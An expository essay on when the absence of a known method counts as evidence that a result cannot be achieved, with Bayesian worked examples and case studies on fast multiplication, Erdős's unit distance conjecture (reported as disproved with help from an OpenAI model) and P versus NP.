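# When "nobody knows how to do it" is evidence that it cannot be done: missing methods and forecasts of AI capabilities

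## When a missing method is evidence that none exists

An argument from missing methods concludes that a result cannot be achieved, or cannot be achieved soon, because no known or published method achieves it. For example, someone might argue that it is impossible to predict the day a large earthquake will strike because nobody has published a method for doing so. People argue the same way about machines, ciphers, open problems in mathematics, and artificial intelligence, where the premise is usually that no published technique gives a computer system some ability.

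An argument from a missing method is a kind of argument from ignorance, which philosophers since John Locke have listed among the fallacies. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) point out in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* that scientists nonetheless rely on arguments from ignorance routinely, as when they call a drug safe because nobody has found side effects. That argument is good if the trials would probably have exposed a harmful drug, and poor if nobody ran proper trials. Arguments from missing methods can be judged in much the same way, and simple arithmetic can show how strong a given one is.

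### Three strengths of the claim

"It cannot be done" can mean that something is impossible outright, because no method exists to be found; that it is impossible with the techniques, materials and theory that somebody already has; or only that nobody will do it within a stated number of years. Someone who doubts earthquake prediction, for example, might think that the physics of rupture rules it out, that present instruments and models are not good enough, or that nobody will manage it in the next twenty years. The first claim implies the other two, but neither of them implies the first.

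In each case, the evidence is that the person making the argument knows of no published method for X. This evidence supports the three claims to different degrees, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone assigns a probability of one third to each of three possibilities: X is attainable with means that somebody already has, X is attainable only with means that nobody has yet, or X is impossible. Suppose also that if existing means were enough, there is an 81% chance that this person would have seen a published method by now. Under the other two possibilities, the person would certainly have seen none, since nobody can publish a method that depends on tools nobody has.

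Taking the missing method into account lowers the probability of "attainable with existing means" from 33% to about 9% and raises each of the other two to about 46%. The probability that X is impossible with known means therefore rises from 67% to 91%. The probability that X is impossible outright rises only from 33% to 46%, and it is still equal to that of "attainable, but only with new means". However thorough the search, failing to find a method cannot distinguish between these last two possibilities.

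Estimating how many years X will take requires more information than the lack of a known method. Suppose there is a 50% chance of reaching X within ten years if existing means are enough, and a 20% chance if somebody has to invent new ones first. The overall chance of X within ten years is then about 13%. If the 20% were 40%, the overall chance would be 23%. The forecast depends mostly on how fast new tools arrive, which has to be estimated from the history of the field or from the length of the run of failures, as in Laplace's rule of succession.

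### The update by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a theorem about how evidence should change a belief. It calculates the probability of a claim after the evidence (the posterior) from its probability before the evidence (the prior) and the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

If X is unattainable, the person making the argument will certainly have heard of no method, provided they can tell a working method from a bogus one. If X is attainable, they may still have heard of none, because a method reaches them only if somebody has found it by now (the discovery chance, d), whoever found it has published it (the publication chance, u), and the person has come across the publication (the retrieval chance, r). Each of these is a probability given that the step before it has happened, so we can multiply them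 without assuming that the steps are independent. If X is attainable, then, the chance that a method has reached the person is d·u·r, and the chance of silence is 1 − d·u·r.

That figure divided by 1 is the likelihood ratio. With p for the prior probability that X is attainable, the posterior is

P(attainable, given silence) = p(1 − d·u·r) / [p(1 − d·u·r) + (1 − p)]

or, in terms of odds, the prior odds multiplied by 1 − d·u·r. The table works three examples from a prior of 50%. The inputs are illustrative; nobody measured them.

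| Situation | d | u | r | Chance of silence if X is attainable | Posterior for "attainable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, open, well-read search | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 16% |
| Little search so far | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 45% |
| Finders keep methods secret | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 48% |

The argument works in the top row. Many capable people have looked for a method and published what they found, and the person making the argument reads what they publish, so the absence of a method would be surprising if one existed. The argument is weak in the middle row because hardly anybody has looked. In the bottom row, somebody would very likely have found any method that exists but kept it secret, so a reader of the open literature learns almost nothing from not seeing one there.

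Because the factors multiply, the product can never exceed the smallest of them, however high the other two are. A strong conclusion therefore requires high values for all three. To bring an even prior below 20%, d·u·r has to exceed 0.75, which means about 0.91 for each factor if they are equal. To bring it below 10%, each has to be about 0.96. People who make the argument in a sentence or two are in effect claiming values like these for all three factors, usually without having thought about more than one.

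No one knows d exactly, either. Someone who thinks d is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2, with u and r at 0.95, should average the two chances of silence, which gives about 0.50 and a posterior of 33%. If X is attainable, the silence also makes the low value of d much more likely than the high one (about 81%). That person should therefore become somewhat more doubtful about X, and also more inclined to think that X is hard to find if it is attainable.

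### What goes into the factors

The discovery chance depends on how many people have looked, for how long, and with what tools. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, illustrates the limiting case, where nobody looks, with bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Finding no tracks is evidence that no bear has visited. But someone who never goes outside will see no tracks whether or not a bear came by, so they learn nothing from the fact that they haven't seen any. A problem that has been famous for fifty years may have received little serious work in that time, and only the work counts towards d. Work on neighbouring problems counts only to the extent that it would have turned up a method for X if one existed.

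Stephens also has an example that fits the publication chance. Suppose a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin. The snow will then be smooth whether or not a bear has passed, so its smoothness is no evidence either way. Researchers who work under military secrecy, or for a firm that depends on a trade secret, are like the friend because they hide what they find.

How much we can infer from such people's silence depends on what they stood to gain by speaking. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023), 325 participants read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether the government's tax reforms had worked. Participants took silence as a sign of bad news when the politician would have liked to give good news. They drew this conclusion more firmly when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member,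 and when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than in the street. The study shows what people infer, which may not be what they should infer, but the same reasoning applies to companies. A company's silence is evidence that it has no method if it needs investors and would announce a method as soon as it had one, but not if the method would be worth more unpublished. So u can fall just when a method becomes valuable, and a figure that was right for a field when nobody cared about it may later be badly wrong.

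The retrieval chance, r, is the chance that the person making the argument would have come across a method that is already public. A column in the Illinois Times describes a friend of the columnist who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen over two decades, saying he would have heard about it. The news was public, but it had received little coverage, and the friend had overestimated his chance of hearing it. Methods are easier to miss than news because they may be published in another discipline or under another name.

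Hahn and colleagues show that this kind of coverage comes in degrees. A railway timetable lists every stop, so a station's absence from it is very good evidence that the train does not stop there. Their other example is a staff picnic, where the organiser reports that Smith has not said he isn't coming. This means nothing if nobody has replied yet, but it becomes stronger evidence that Smith is coming as more people reply, and once everybody else has replied, he probably is. The research literature on X might cover nearly all the existing methods or very few of them, and a person who has read only a few well-known papers cannot tell which.

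Historians deal with the same chain of steps. In *Inference from absence*, Wallach (2019) cites the historian Henige's observation that a past event leaves a usable trace only if somebody witnessed and recorded it, the record survived, and somebody later found and understood it. Understanding matters for methods too. A reader may have the right paper and not see that it solves the problem, so r has to cover that possibility.

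### When absent evidence counts

Stephens argues that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which the astronomer Carl Sagan made popular, is false whenever three conditions hold. We must be uncertain about the hypothesis, and the evidence we looked for must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. We must also take account of everything else we know, including whether someone may have hidden the evidence. If finding the evidence would have raised the probability of the hypothesis, then looking and not finding it must lower that probability, though the drop may be tiny. Stephens adds that the argument does not settle how large the drop is, or what we should believe once other evidence is in.

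Several philosophers have tried to find something true in the slogan. According to Strevens's *Objective evidence and absence*, Elliott Sober reads it as meaning that absent evidence is typically weak evidence. Sober's main example is the fossil record. Failing to find a fossil midway between two living species counts against their having a common ancestor, but only slightly, because so few organisms leave fossils that anyone digs up. For methods, this corresponds to a small d·u·r. Strevens prefers to read the slogan as saying that absent evidence is typically not objective evidence, because the probabilities behind it have no objective basis. That worry applies with some force to missing methods. The probability of silence if X is unattainable is 1 as a matter of logic, but d is an estimate, and well-informed people can differ widely about it.

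Wallach argues that absence gives a conclusion respectable support only if the evidence was highly expected. This is a higher standard than Stephens's, but the two are compatible because Stephens asks only when absence counts at all. Wallach's own field, archaeology, often meets the higher standard, because people who live in a place for generations leave a lot of rubbish behind. In the 1930s Judith Marquet-Krause dug at Et-Tell, generally taken to be the biblical city of Ai, and found no significant remains from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. Many scholars concluded that the biblical story of the city's conquest did not happen, and a larger excavation thirty years later confirmed her findings. Missing fossils have been less reliable evidence. Coelacanths, a group of ancient fishes, vanish from the fossil record 66 million years ago, and scientists thought they were extinct until living ones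 were found in the twentieth century.

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, treat the textbook fallacies as weak arguments rather than unsound ones. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" has the same form as many respectable inferences. Hahn and colleagues explain that it is weak because our tests would be poor at detecting ghosts and because ghosts were improbable to start with. Their framework closely fits the formula above. It describes a test by its sensitivity, the chance that it gives a positive result when there is something to detect, and by its rate of false alarms. Searching the literature for a method is such a test, with a sensitivity of d·u·r and, for a competent reader, no false alarms. Finding one working method therefore proves that X is attainable, but failing to find one, for however long, doesn't prove that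 X is unattainable unless the sensitivity is perfect.

### Eva and Hartmann's theorem

The formula treats "a method exists" as a single yes-or-no matter. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove a more general result that allows for any number of methods. Their subject is the inference from "I have found no good argument for H" to "H is probably false", with the existence of God as the running example. If one reads "methods that achieve X" for "good arguments for H", and takes H to be the claim that X is attainable, the theorem applies directly. Let F be the statement that one has not yet found a method. The conditions are these:

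- One is not certain how many methods there are. Each possible number i has a probability yᵢ below 1.
- The probability that X is attainable, given that there are i methods, is hᵢ, and it rises with i.
- The probability of having found none, given that there are i, is fᵢ, and it falls as i rises.
- Once the number of methods is fixed, whether one has found any of them has no further bearing on whether X is attainable.

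The theorem then states that F lowers the probability of H if there are two numbers i > j, both with some probability of being the true count, such that fᵢ is smaller than fⱼ and hᵢ is larger than hⱼ. (The 2017 manuscript prints both of these inequalities the wrong way round, which its own second and third conditions rule out.)

The conditions are easy to meet for methods. If there is no method, X is unattainable, so h₀ is 0. If there is at least one, X is attainable, so every other hᵢ is 1, and "rises" has to mean "never falls". The fourth condition holds automatically, because the number of methods already determines whether X is attainable. The only other requirements are that the person is unsure whether a method exists and has had some chance of finding one. The theorem gives only the direction of the change, and finding its size still requires d, u and r.

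The number of possible methods also matters, which the simple formula hides. Suppose that each method that exists has a 20% chance of having reached the person by now, independently of the others, and that the prior probability that any method exists is 50%. If there could be only one method, not having heard of it lowers that probability to 44%. If there would be ten, the chance of missing them all is about 11%, and the probability falls to about 10%. So the argument is stronger for results that could be reached in many ways than for results that could be reached in only one. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because ten methods that all depend on the same missing instrument will all remain unknown while it is missing.

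The proof borrows its structure from the "no alternatives argument" of Richard Dawid, Hartmann and Jan Sprenger, which holds that a scientific theory gains support when scientists look for rivals to it and find none. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument* objects to their assumption that a theory is more likely to be true the fewer rivals fit the same data. He thinks the argument gives no reason to count such considerations as evidence to anyone who wasn't already willing to. Whether or not this objection succeeds against the original argument, it does little damage here, because a working method for X entails that X is attainable. The objection would apply if somebody counted promising approaches instead of methods, since promising approaches may all fail, and it is not obvious that having five rather than two makes success more likely.

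### The missing impossibility proof

Eva and Hartmann devote most of their discussion to the objection that if the lack of arguments for H counts against H, then the lack of arguments against H should count in its favour. When nobody has published a method for X, very often nobody has published a proof that X is impossible either. By the same reasoning, X would then probably be attainable, and the two inferences could cancel out.

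Eva and Hartmann concede much of this. They agree that a person who considers only the lack of evidence for a claim, or only the lack of evidence against it, has left out relevant evidence and will usually reason badly. But they reply that in some settings only the lack of evidence for the claim needs considering, an idea they take from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. Hanson held that claims that something exists and claims that it does not exist are not on a par. In his view, what people call a proof that there are no green goblins is normally just the observation that there is no good reason to think there are any. There is no separate body of evidence against goblins to find, so a person who has looked only for evidence in favour has not missed any. Eva and Hartmann describe this asymmetry as controversial, and their defence relies on the weaker claim that it holds in some cases.

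The question is easier to settle for methods than for gods or goblins, because the formula can also account for the absence of an impossibility proof. Let e be the chance that, if X were impossible, the person would have heard of a proof by now. The likelihood ratio becomes (1 − d·u·r) / (1 − e). With the figures from the top row of the table and e at zero, the posterior probability that X is possible is 16%, as before. If e is 0.5, it is 27%. If e equals d·u·r, the missing proof and the missing method cancel out, and the posterior returns to 50%. If e is 0.95, the missing proof outweighs the missing method, and the posterior is 79%.

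The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether people in the field normally produce impossibility proofs. Mathematicians do, so the objection is a serious one for their problems, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has replied to it for the P versus NP problem. For most machines, and for most abilities one might want an AI system to have, it is hard to say what a proof of impossibility would look like. In those cases e is close to zero whether or not X is attainable, so the lack of a proof is almost no evidence that X is attainable.

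### Existence proofs and independent reasons

People rarely start with an even prior on whether X is possible, and two kinds of consideration often move that prior a long way. An existence proof is evidence that X can be done, but it doesn't supply a usable method. Birds, for example, are an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight. An independent reason for impossibility is a theorem, physical law or measured limit that counts against X whether or not anyone has searched for a method. The conservation of energy, for example, would count against a perpetual motion machine even if nobody had ever tried to build one.

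Neither belongs in the likelihood ratio, which depends only on how surprising it would be, supposing that X is attainable, that no method has come to light. Seeing a bird changes how probable it was, before counting the engineers' failures, that there was a way to build a flying machine. It does not change how many engineers have worked on the problem or whether they publish. With the strong search in the top row of the table, the lack of a known method multiplies the odds on "attainable" by 0.19, whatever those odds were. Someone who starts at 95% ends at about 78%, and someone who starts at 5% ends at about 1%. Two people can therefore agree entirely about the search and still be this far apart, and more argument about the search will not bring them together.

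An existence proof also changes what a missing method is evidence for. If the proof shows that X is possible, the missing method can only be evidence that existing means are not enough. Suppose the odds were even that they are enough. If the evidence is as strong as in the top row, that probability falls to about 16%, leaving 84% for X needing means that nobody has yet. How much an existence proof rules out depends on how closely the existing thing resembles X. A bird shows that something heavier than air can fly, but not that something as heavy as a man and an engine can.

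In practice, the prior and the update are not fully separate. An existence proof may draw people into a search and so raise d over the following years, while a widely believed argument for impossibility may keep them out and lower it. If no method is found after people accept such an argument, that is weak evidence, because the belief itself discouraged the search. Expert opinion can lead to a related mistake. When experts say that X is impossible, they may have a physical law in mind, or they may only mean that they and their colleagues have never seen a method. If they mean the latter, their opinion already reflects the missing method, so lowering the prior because of that opinion and then updating on the missing method counts the same evidence twice.

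## Two mathematical conjectures that fell: fast multiplication and unit distances

Around 1956 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could multiply two long numbers in substantially fewer steps than the one children learn at school. According to the University of Seville's *Multiplication is easier than you might think*, he reasoned that people had been multiplying that way for about four thousand years and would have found a better method by now if there were one. In 1960 a student who had heard the conjecture at a seminar refuted it in less than a week.

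### Kolmogorov's conjecture and Karatsuba's algorithm

The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Two n-digit numbers need n² of these small products, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Mathematicians write M(n) for the number of elementary steps the best possible method needs. They knew that M(n) is at most of the order of n², because the school method achieves that, and at least 2n, because any method has to read all the digits. Kolmogorov conjectured that M(n) grows like n², which would mean that no method, known or unknown, is faster than the school method by more than a constant factor.

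Kolmogorov stated the conjecture in the autumn of 1960 at a Moscow University seminar on cybernetics, where the 23-year-old Anatoly Karatsuba was in the audience. In a passage from *The complexity of computations* (1995) that the University of Seville page quotes, Karatsuba recalled that he set out to find a lower bound for M(n), which a proof of the conjecture required. Within the week he noticed that the algorithm he was using multiplied n-digit numbers in about n^1.585 steps. He told Kolmogorov, who became "very agitated", explained the method at the next seminar meeting, and then discontinued the seminar.

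Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* illustrates Karatsuba's method with 12 × 34. The school method forms four products: 1 × 3 = 3, 1 × 4 = 4, 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8. The 3 counts hundreds, the 4 and the 6 count tens, and the 8 counts units, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. The answer depends only on the sum of the 4 and the 6, which Karatsuba's method finds without computing either. It adds the digits of each number, which gives 3 and 7, and multiplies these to get 21. This is the sum of all four school products, so subtracting the 3 and the 8 leaves 10, the number of tens. Karatsuba's method therefore uses three products (3, 8 and 21) instead of four, but requires some extra adding and subtracting.

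The saving grows with length because the trick also works on blocks of digits. Two four-digit numbers can be multiplied by splitting each into two-digit halves and forming three products of halves. Each of those takes three single-digit products, for a total of nine instead of 16. Numbers with 1,024 digits can be halved ten times, which leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 digit products where the school method needs 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. (The sum of two digits can have two digits, which complicates the count slightly. Gashkov and Sergeev (2020), in *Multiplication*, give a version that avoids the problem by using differences.) Doubling the length now triples the work instead of quadrupling it, and the exponent is 1.585 because 2 raised to that power is about 3.

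### Four thousand years of use

In The Conversation's *Multiplication of two numbers is easy, right?*, David Harvey, a mathematician who works on multiplication, calls Kolmogorov's reasoning a superb example of the argument from ignorance. He means that it is a fallacy, but the argument would have been a good one if mathematicians had spent those four thousand years looking for a faster method. It failed because the discovery chance, d, was low. Someone who starts from even odds and counts all that time as search might set d at 0.9, with u and r at 0.95, and conclude that the probability of a faster method is 16%. If d is really 0.1, the probability is 48%, barely below the even odds they started from.

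There are good reasons to put d near the lower figure. People who multiply by hand mostly multiply short numbers, and on those Karatsuba's method saves little and is harder to keep track of. Even on a computer, the extra additions outweigh the saving when the numbers are short. According to Scientific American, the programming language Python switches from the school method to Karatsuba's only when numbers reach about 630 decimal digits. Before computers, hardly anyone needed to multiply numbers that long, so a merchant or an astronomer who multiplied every day was not searching for a faster method and would have had little use for one.

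Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out a technique now known as the fast Fourier transform to calculate the orbits of asteroids. The fastest known ways of multiplying very long numbers depend on it, so he had a main ingredient of a method much faster than Karatsuba's. But according to the University of Seville page, he did not consider improving on the school method, which was good enough for the numbers he dealt with.

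The question of the minimum number of steps was also new. According to Gashkov and Sergeev, there was no theory in which one could ask precisely how fast an algorithm is until the twentieth century, and the study of complexity began with Claude Shannon's work in the 1930s and 1940s. This history is hard to reconcile with Scientific American's claim that mathematicians had suspected since antiquity that n² was a speed limit. If Kolmogorov first posed the problem in about 1956, the real search had lasted about four years when Karatsuba joined it, and probably few people had taken part.

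There was already some evidence against the conjecture. Gashkov and Sergeev list several cases in which mathematicians had found ways to do familiar calculations in fewer steps. In 1939 Alfred Brauer published a method of raising numbers to a power that was about twice as fast as the obvious one. In the 1950s Theodore Motzkin in the United States, and later two Soviet students, found ways to evaluate a polynomial with about half the usual number of multiplications. These results only halved the work, whereas Karatsuba's changed how fast it grows. Still, they showed that standard procedures could be improved even after centuries of use, which should have cast doubt on Kolmogorov's premise.

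Multiplication now has another conjectured speed limit. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n log n log log n steps, and conjectured that n log n was both achievable and the best possible. Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven achieved it in 2019, though their proof covers only numbers too long to write out in the observable universe, even at one hydrogen atom per digit. Nobody has proved that n log n is the limit. Harvey would be very surprised if it were not, but he points out that Kolmogorov's conjectured limit turned out to be wrong. The lack of a faster method is better evidence this time, because specialists have been trying to speed up multiplication for decades. But it is weaker evidence than those decades suggest, because until 2019 they were trying to reach n log n, not beat it.

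### The unit distance conjecture

Mathematicians had put far more deliberate work into the second conjecture. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points placed one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n.

A grid gives more unit pairs if it is scaled so that the unit is a longer distance that occurs in more directions. On a grid of whole-number points, a point has 12 others at distance 5: four along the rows and columns, and eight more because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes these distances 1, so a large grid has nearly six unit pairs for each point instead of two. Erdős chose distances that occur in more and more directions as the grid grows, and obtained n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The extra term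 in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n increases, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. In its weaker form, the conjecture is that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. The best upper bound anyone has proved is much higher, on the order of n^(4/3). Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved it in 1984.

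OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The company describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that its staff had been testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) reports that Lijie Chen of OpenAI used the model to produce the proof, and that his colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified it. Nine mathematicians then published a shorter proof, which they had checked themselves, along with signed comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, describes the model's original proof as completely valid.

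The theorem is that for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances. The nine mathematicians' version gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture. Sawin raised it to 0.014, so doubling the number of points adds about 1% to the number of unit-distance pairs per point. The true exponent could be anywhere from 1.014 to 4/3.

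### How the construction works

The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Algebraic number theory studies many larger systems of this kind, each with a degree that measures its size. The numbers in a system of high degree form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, which can be projected onto the plane without any two landing on the same point.

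For a suitable family of these systems, a number that has length 1 in the plane also has length 1 in all the other projections. Adding it to a lattice point is therefore a short step in the high-dimensional space. The construction uses all the lattice points inside a region of fixed size. Whenever one of these steps leads from one of these points to another, the two are a unit distance apart in the plane. In a system of high degree, most steps lead out of the region, but if there are enough steps, many still stay inside.

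The rest of the proof compares two growth rates. As the degree f rises, both the number of points in the region and the average number of steps per point that stay inside it can grow exponentially. If, to use invented figures, there were n = 1,000^f points and 2^f such steps per point, each point would have on average about n^0.1 neighbours at distance 1, because 2 is about 1,000^0.1. That would give about n^1.1 pairs, with the same exponent however large f became. The proof must then show that there is an endless sequence of systems in which the steps multiply fast enough to outweigh the losses, such as those at the edge of the region. It relies for this on infinite class field towers, which number theorists had long known how to construct.

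### Eighty years of work, mostly in one direction

Mathematicians had given this problem serious attention. Noga Alon, one of the nine, thinks it fair to say that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Erdős lectured on it repeatedly and offered money for a proof or disproof, first $300 and later $500. In April 2026 Bloom put it on a list of the ten best Erdős problems, partly to answer people who assumed that such problems were open only because nobody had tried them. Alon and colleagues' proof appeared about a month later.

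But most of this work went into trying to prove the conjecture, according to Bloom, and the published record supports this. Ágoston and Pálvölgyi (2020), in *An improved constant factor for the unit distance problem*, remark that mathematicians had improved the upper bound several times while Erdős's lower bound had not moved. Their main result cuts the constant in the upper bound from 8 to 1.94. Ten months before the disproof, *Erdős's unit distance problem and rigidity* (2025) described Erdős's construction as conjecturally optimal and discussed why every attempt to lower the upper bound had stalled at the same point.

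An attempt to prove a conjecture can turn up a counterexample by accident. Karatsuba's did because it led him to break a long multiplication into shorter ones and count them, and a way of saving steps would show up in that count. Attempts to bound unit distances from above mostly study how points and circles can meet, so they could go on for decades without giving anyone a reason to consider class field towers.

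Bloom lists four conditions that a mathematician had to meet to find the counterexample. They had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to carry his grid over to other number systems, and know enough class field theory to recognise that existing results would finish the job. To use invented figures, if 200 people met the first condition and each of the other three held independently for one in ten of them, each person would have had a one in a thousand chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 18%. With u and r at 0.95, the lack of a construction would then lower a 50% prior only to 46%. The real chance of meeting all four conditions may have been lower, because the people who thought about the geometric problem were mostly not the people who knew the number theory. Melanie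 Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar, two of the number theorists among the nine, had never come across the problem before they saw the solution.

The nine describe only one attempt at a disproof, and it came close to the answer. Jacob Tsimerman briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of bounded degree. He considered letting the degree grow, but found the prospect "very scary" because such calculations are long and often come to nothing. In the same paper, Will Sawin explains that the easier route, taking larger and larger regions of any one fixed number system, only gives Erdős's old bound again. Anyone who tried this first would reasonably have concluded that changing the number system made no difference.

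Tsimerman's attempt also shows why d is hard to estimate from the literature. Mathematicians seldom publish constructions that fail, and his became known only because somebody else's succeeded. When a lower bound has not improved since 1946, readers cannot tell whether a hundred people have tried to improve it or nobody has.

### Why people believed it

Mathematicians had more reason to believe the conjecture than the lack of a counterexample. Kim Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, attributes their belief partly to a 2025 theorem of Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann, which shows that a similar bound holds for most ways of measuring distance. The theorem was reasonable evidence, but ordinary distance is not a typical case. The square of an ordinary distance is a sum of two squares. Erdős's grid relies on this fact, and the counterexample uses the same arithmetic.

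Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, expected the unit distance conjecture to be true for a different reason. He expected this because Larry Guth and Nets Katz had almost completely settled a closely related conjecture of Erdős's, about the smallest number of different distances n points can determine, and Erdős had been right. Gowers writes that in the little time he spent on the unit distance conjecture, he never thought of trying to disprove it.

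Bloom supposes that Erdős was encouraged by the decades in which nobody improved on his grid. If so, part of the evidence was circular, because belief in the conjecture had kept people from looking hard for a better construction. Kolmogorov's argument was not circular in this way. People had not looked for faster multiplication either, but only because they had no use for it.

Experts had spent far more hours on the unit distance problem than on fast multiplication. In both cases, only a small share of those hours could have produced the missing method, though this is easier to see afterwards. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Even so, someone in 2025 could have checked how many published papers tried to build a better set of points, and would have found that nearly all the recorded progress was on upper bounds for the number of unit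 distances.

Both arguments would have failed even with the weaker conclusion that the result was out of reach with known means. Karatsuba needed only school algebra. Wood believes that a group with the nine authors' expertise would have found a counterexample a month earlier if they had been given a reason to look and had worked for about as long as the nine spent studying the model's proof. The components of a method were in print but no complete method was, so the error was not in the retrieval chance. Few geometers read the literature containing those components, which lowered the chance that anyone would combine them.

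These two cases don't show how often such conjectures are disproved. OpenAI's staff ran their model on a collection of problems, and the unit distance disproof was the success they announced. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), calls the disproof impressive but estimates that for every proof AI has found, people have tried it on hundreds of other problems without making progress.

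## P versus NP: more than fifty years without a fast algorithm

Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for a large family of puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. One of their main reasons is that nobody has found one. Kolmogorov had the same reason for thinking that nobody could speed up multiplication, but far more people have looked for a fast way to solve these puzzles, and many of them badly needed it.

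A jigsaw is a puzzle of this kind. There are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to put 450 pieces into 450 places, even without rotating any. Suppose there is no picture to go by and many edges fit one another, so a wrong join may not show until much later. Anyone can check a finished jigsaw by looking at each join once, but finding the right arrangement might mean trying a huge number of wrong ones. In *P ?= NP*, Aaronson (2017) introduces the problem with jigsaws, airline timetables and encrypted messages, and asks whether there is always a much faster way than trying the possibilities one by one.

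Computer scientists define "fast" by how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the puzzle when written down. An algorithm runs in "polynomial time" if it takes at most about n^k steps, for some fixed k. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, and one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Do these pieces make a rectangle?" is in NP because the finished rectangle is the proof. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the open question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that P = NP.

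### One algorithm for thousands of problems

In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that a problem called 3SAT is at least as hard as anything else in NP. The task is to decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, each with a form like "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A computer can quickly translate any jigsaw into a 3SAT problem, using statements such as "piece 17 is in the top left corner", so that the conditions can all hold exactly when the jigsaw has a solution. It can do the same with every other problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for 3SAT would give fast algorithms for them all. Researchers call a problem in NP with this property NP-complete. By 2014 they had found tens of thousands. Aaronson's *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* lists versions of airline scheduling, protein folding, chip design and winning at Super Mario Bros. among them.

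People who looked for a fast algorithm for any one of these problems were therefore all looking for the same thing. *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?*, a blog post by Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan (Lipton 2014), quotes the quantum computing researcher Aram Harrow as saying that before anybody understood NP-completeness, thousands of researchers in separate fields were unwittingly trying to put 3SAT into P. Work on a neighbouring problem usually counts only partly towards the discovery chance, d, but here it counts in full, because a theorem guarantees that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. The early searchers also had no reason to think the task hopeless, unlike the geometers who trusted Erdős about unit distances.

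### Aaronson's arguments from failure

Aaronson's *Reasons to believe* (2006) gives ten arguments for thinking that P and NP differ. The first is that, after half a century, nobody knew a way of solving Circuit-SAT, a close relative of 3SAT, that was essentially better than trying every possibility. Aaronson thinks that when decades of research fail to find a mathematical object, and there was no prior reason to expect it to exist, it is usually right to conjecture that it doesn't. He accepts that there are counterexamples, but says that such conjectures have 'succeeded' much more often, in less famous cases, though he gives no count to support this.

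For 3SAT, researchers have improved on brute force. Aaronson's 2017 survey mentions an algorithm that takes about (4/3)ⁿ steps, where n is now the number of statements. For 100 statements, that is about three trillion steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for brute force. But each extra statement increases the number of steps by a third, so the algorithm is not polynomial.

He next argues that industry has failed too. Companies wanted fast ways to test whether a number is prime and to solve linear programs (problems of making the best use of limited resources), and both tasks had methods that worked well in practice long before anyone proved that fast algorithms existed. Companies want fast algorithms for NP-complete problems just as much. The best programs for 3SAT do surprisingly well on some kinds of input but fail on others, such as those that come from factoring large numbers. Companies don't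 need to prove that their algorithms work, so their goal was easier than the mathematicians'.

The other two factors, u and r, are probably high as well, though not for every kind of algorithm. A practical method would break nearly all the encryption on the internet, so an intelligence agency that found one might well hide it, but anyone else could claim a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. As for r, amateurs announce so many solutions that experts cannot read them all. When a reader of *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton, 2019) asked who would check a proof of P = NP from an unknown author, Lipton agreed that many people claim proofs and few read them. Someone could get round this by breaking a few codes in public, but not with an algorithm that was correct but very slow.

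### Nobody has proved P ≠ NP either

Eva and Hartmann's symmetry objection applies here, since nobody has proved that P and NP differ. Aaronson replies that it is hard to explain why nobody has found a fast algorithm if P = NP, but easy to explain why nobody has found a proof if P ≠ NP. In the terms used earlier, e, the chance that a proof would have reached us by now if the algorithm were impossible, is far below d·u·r.

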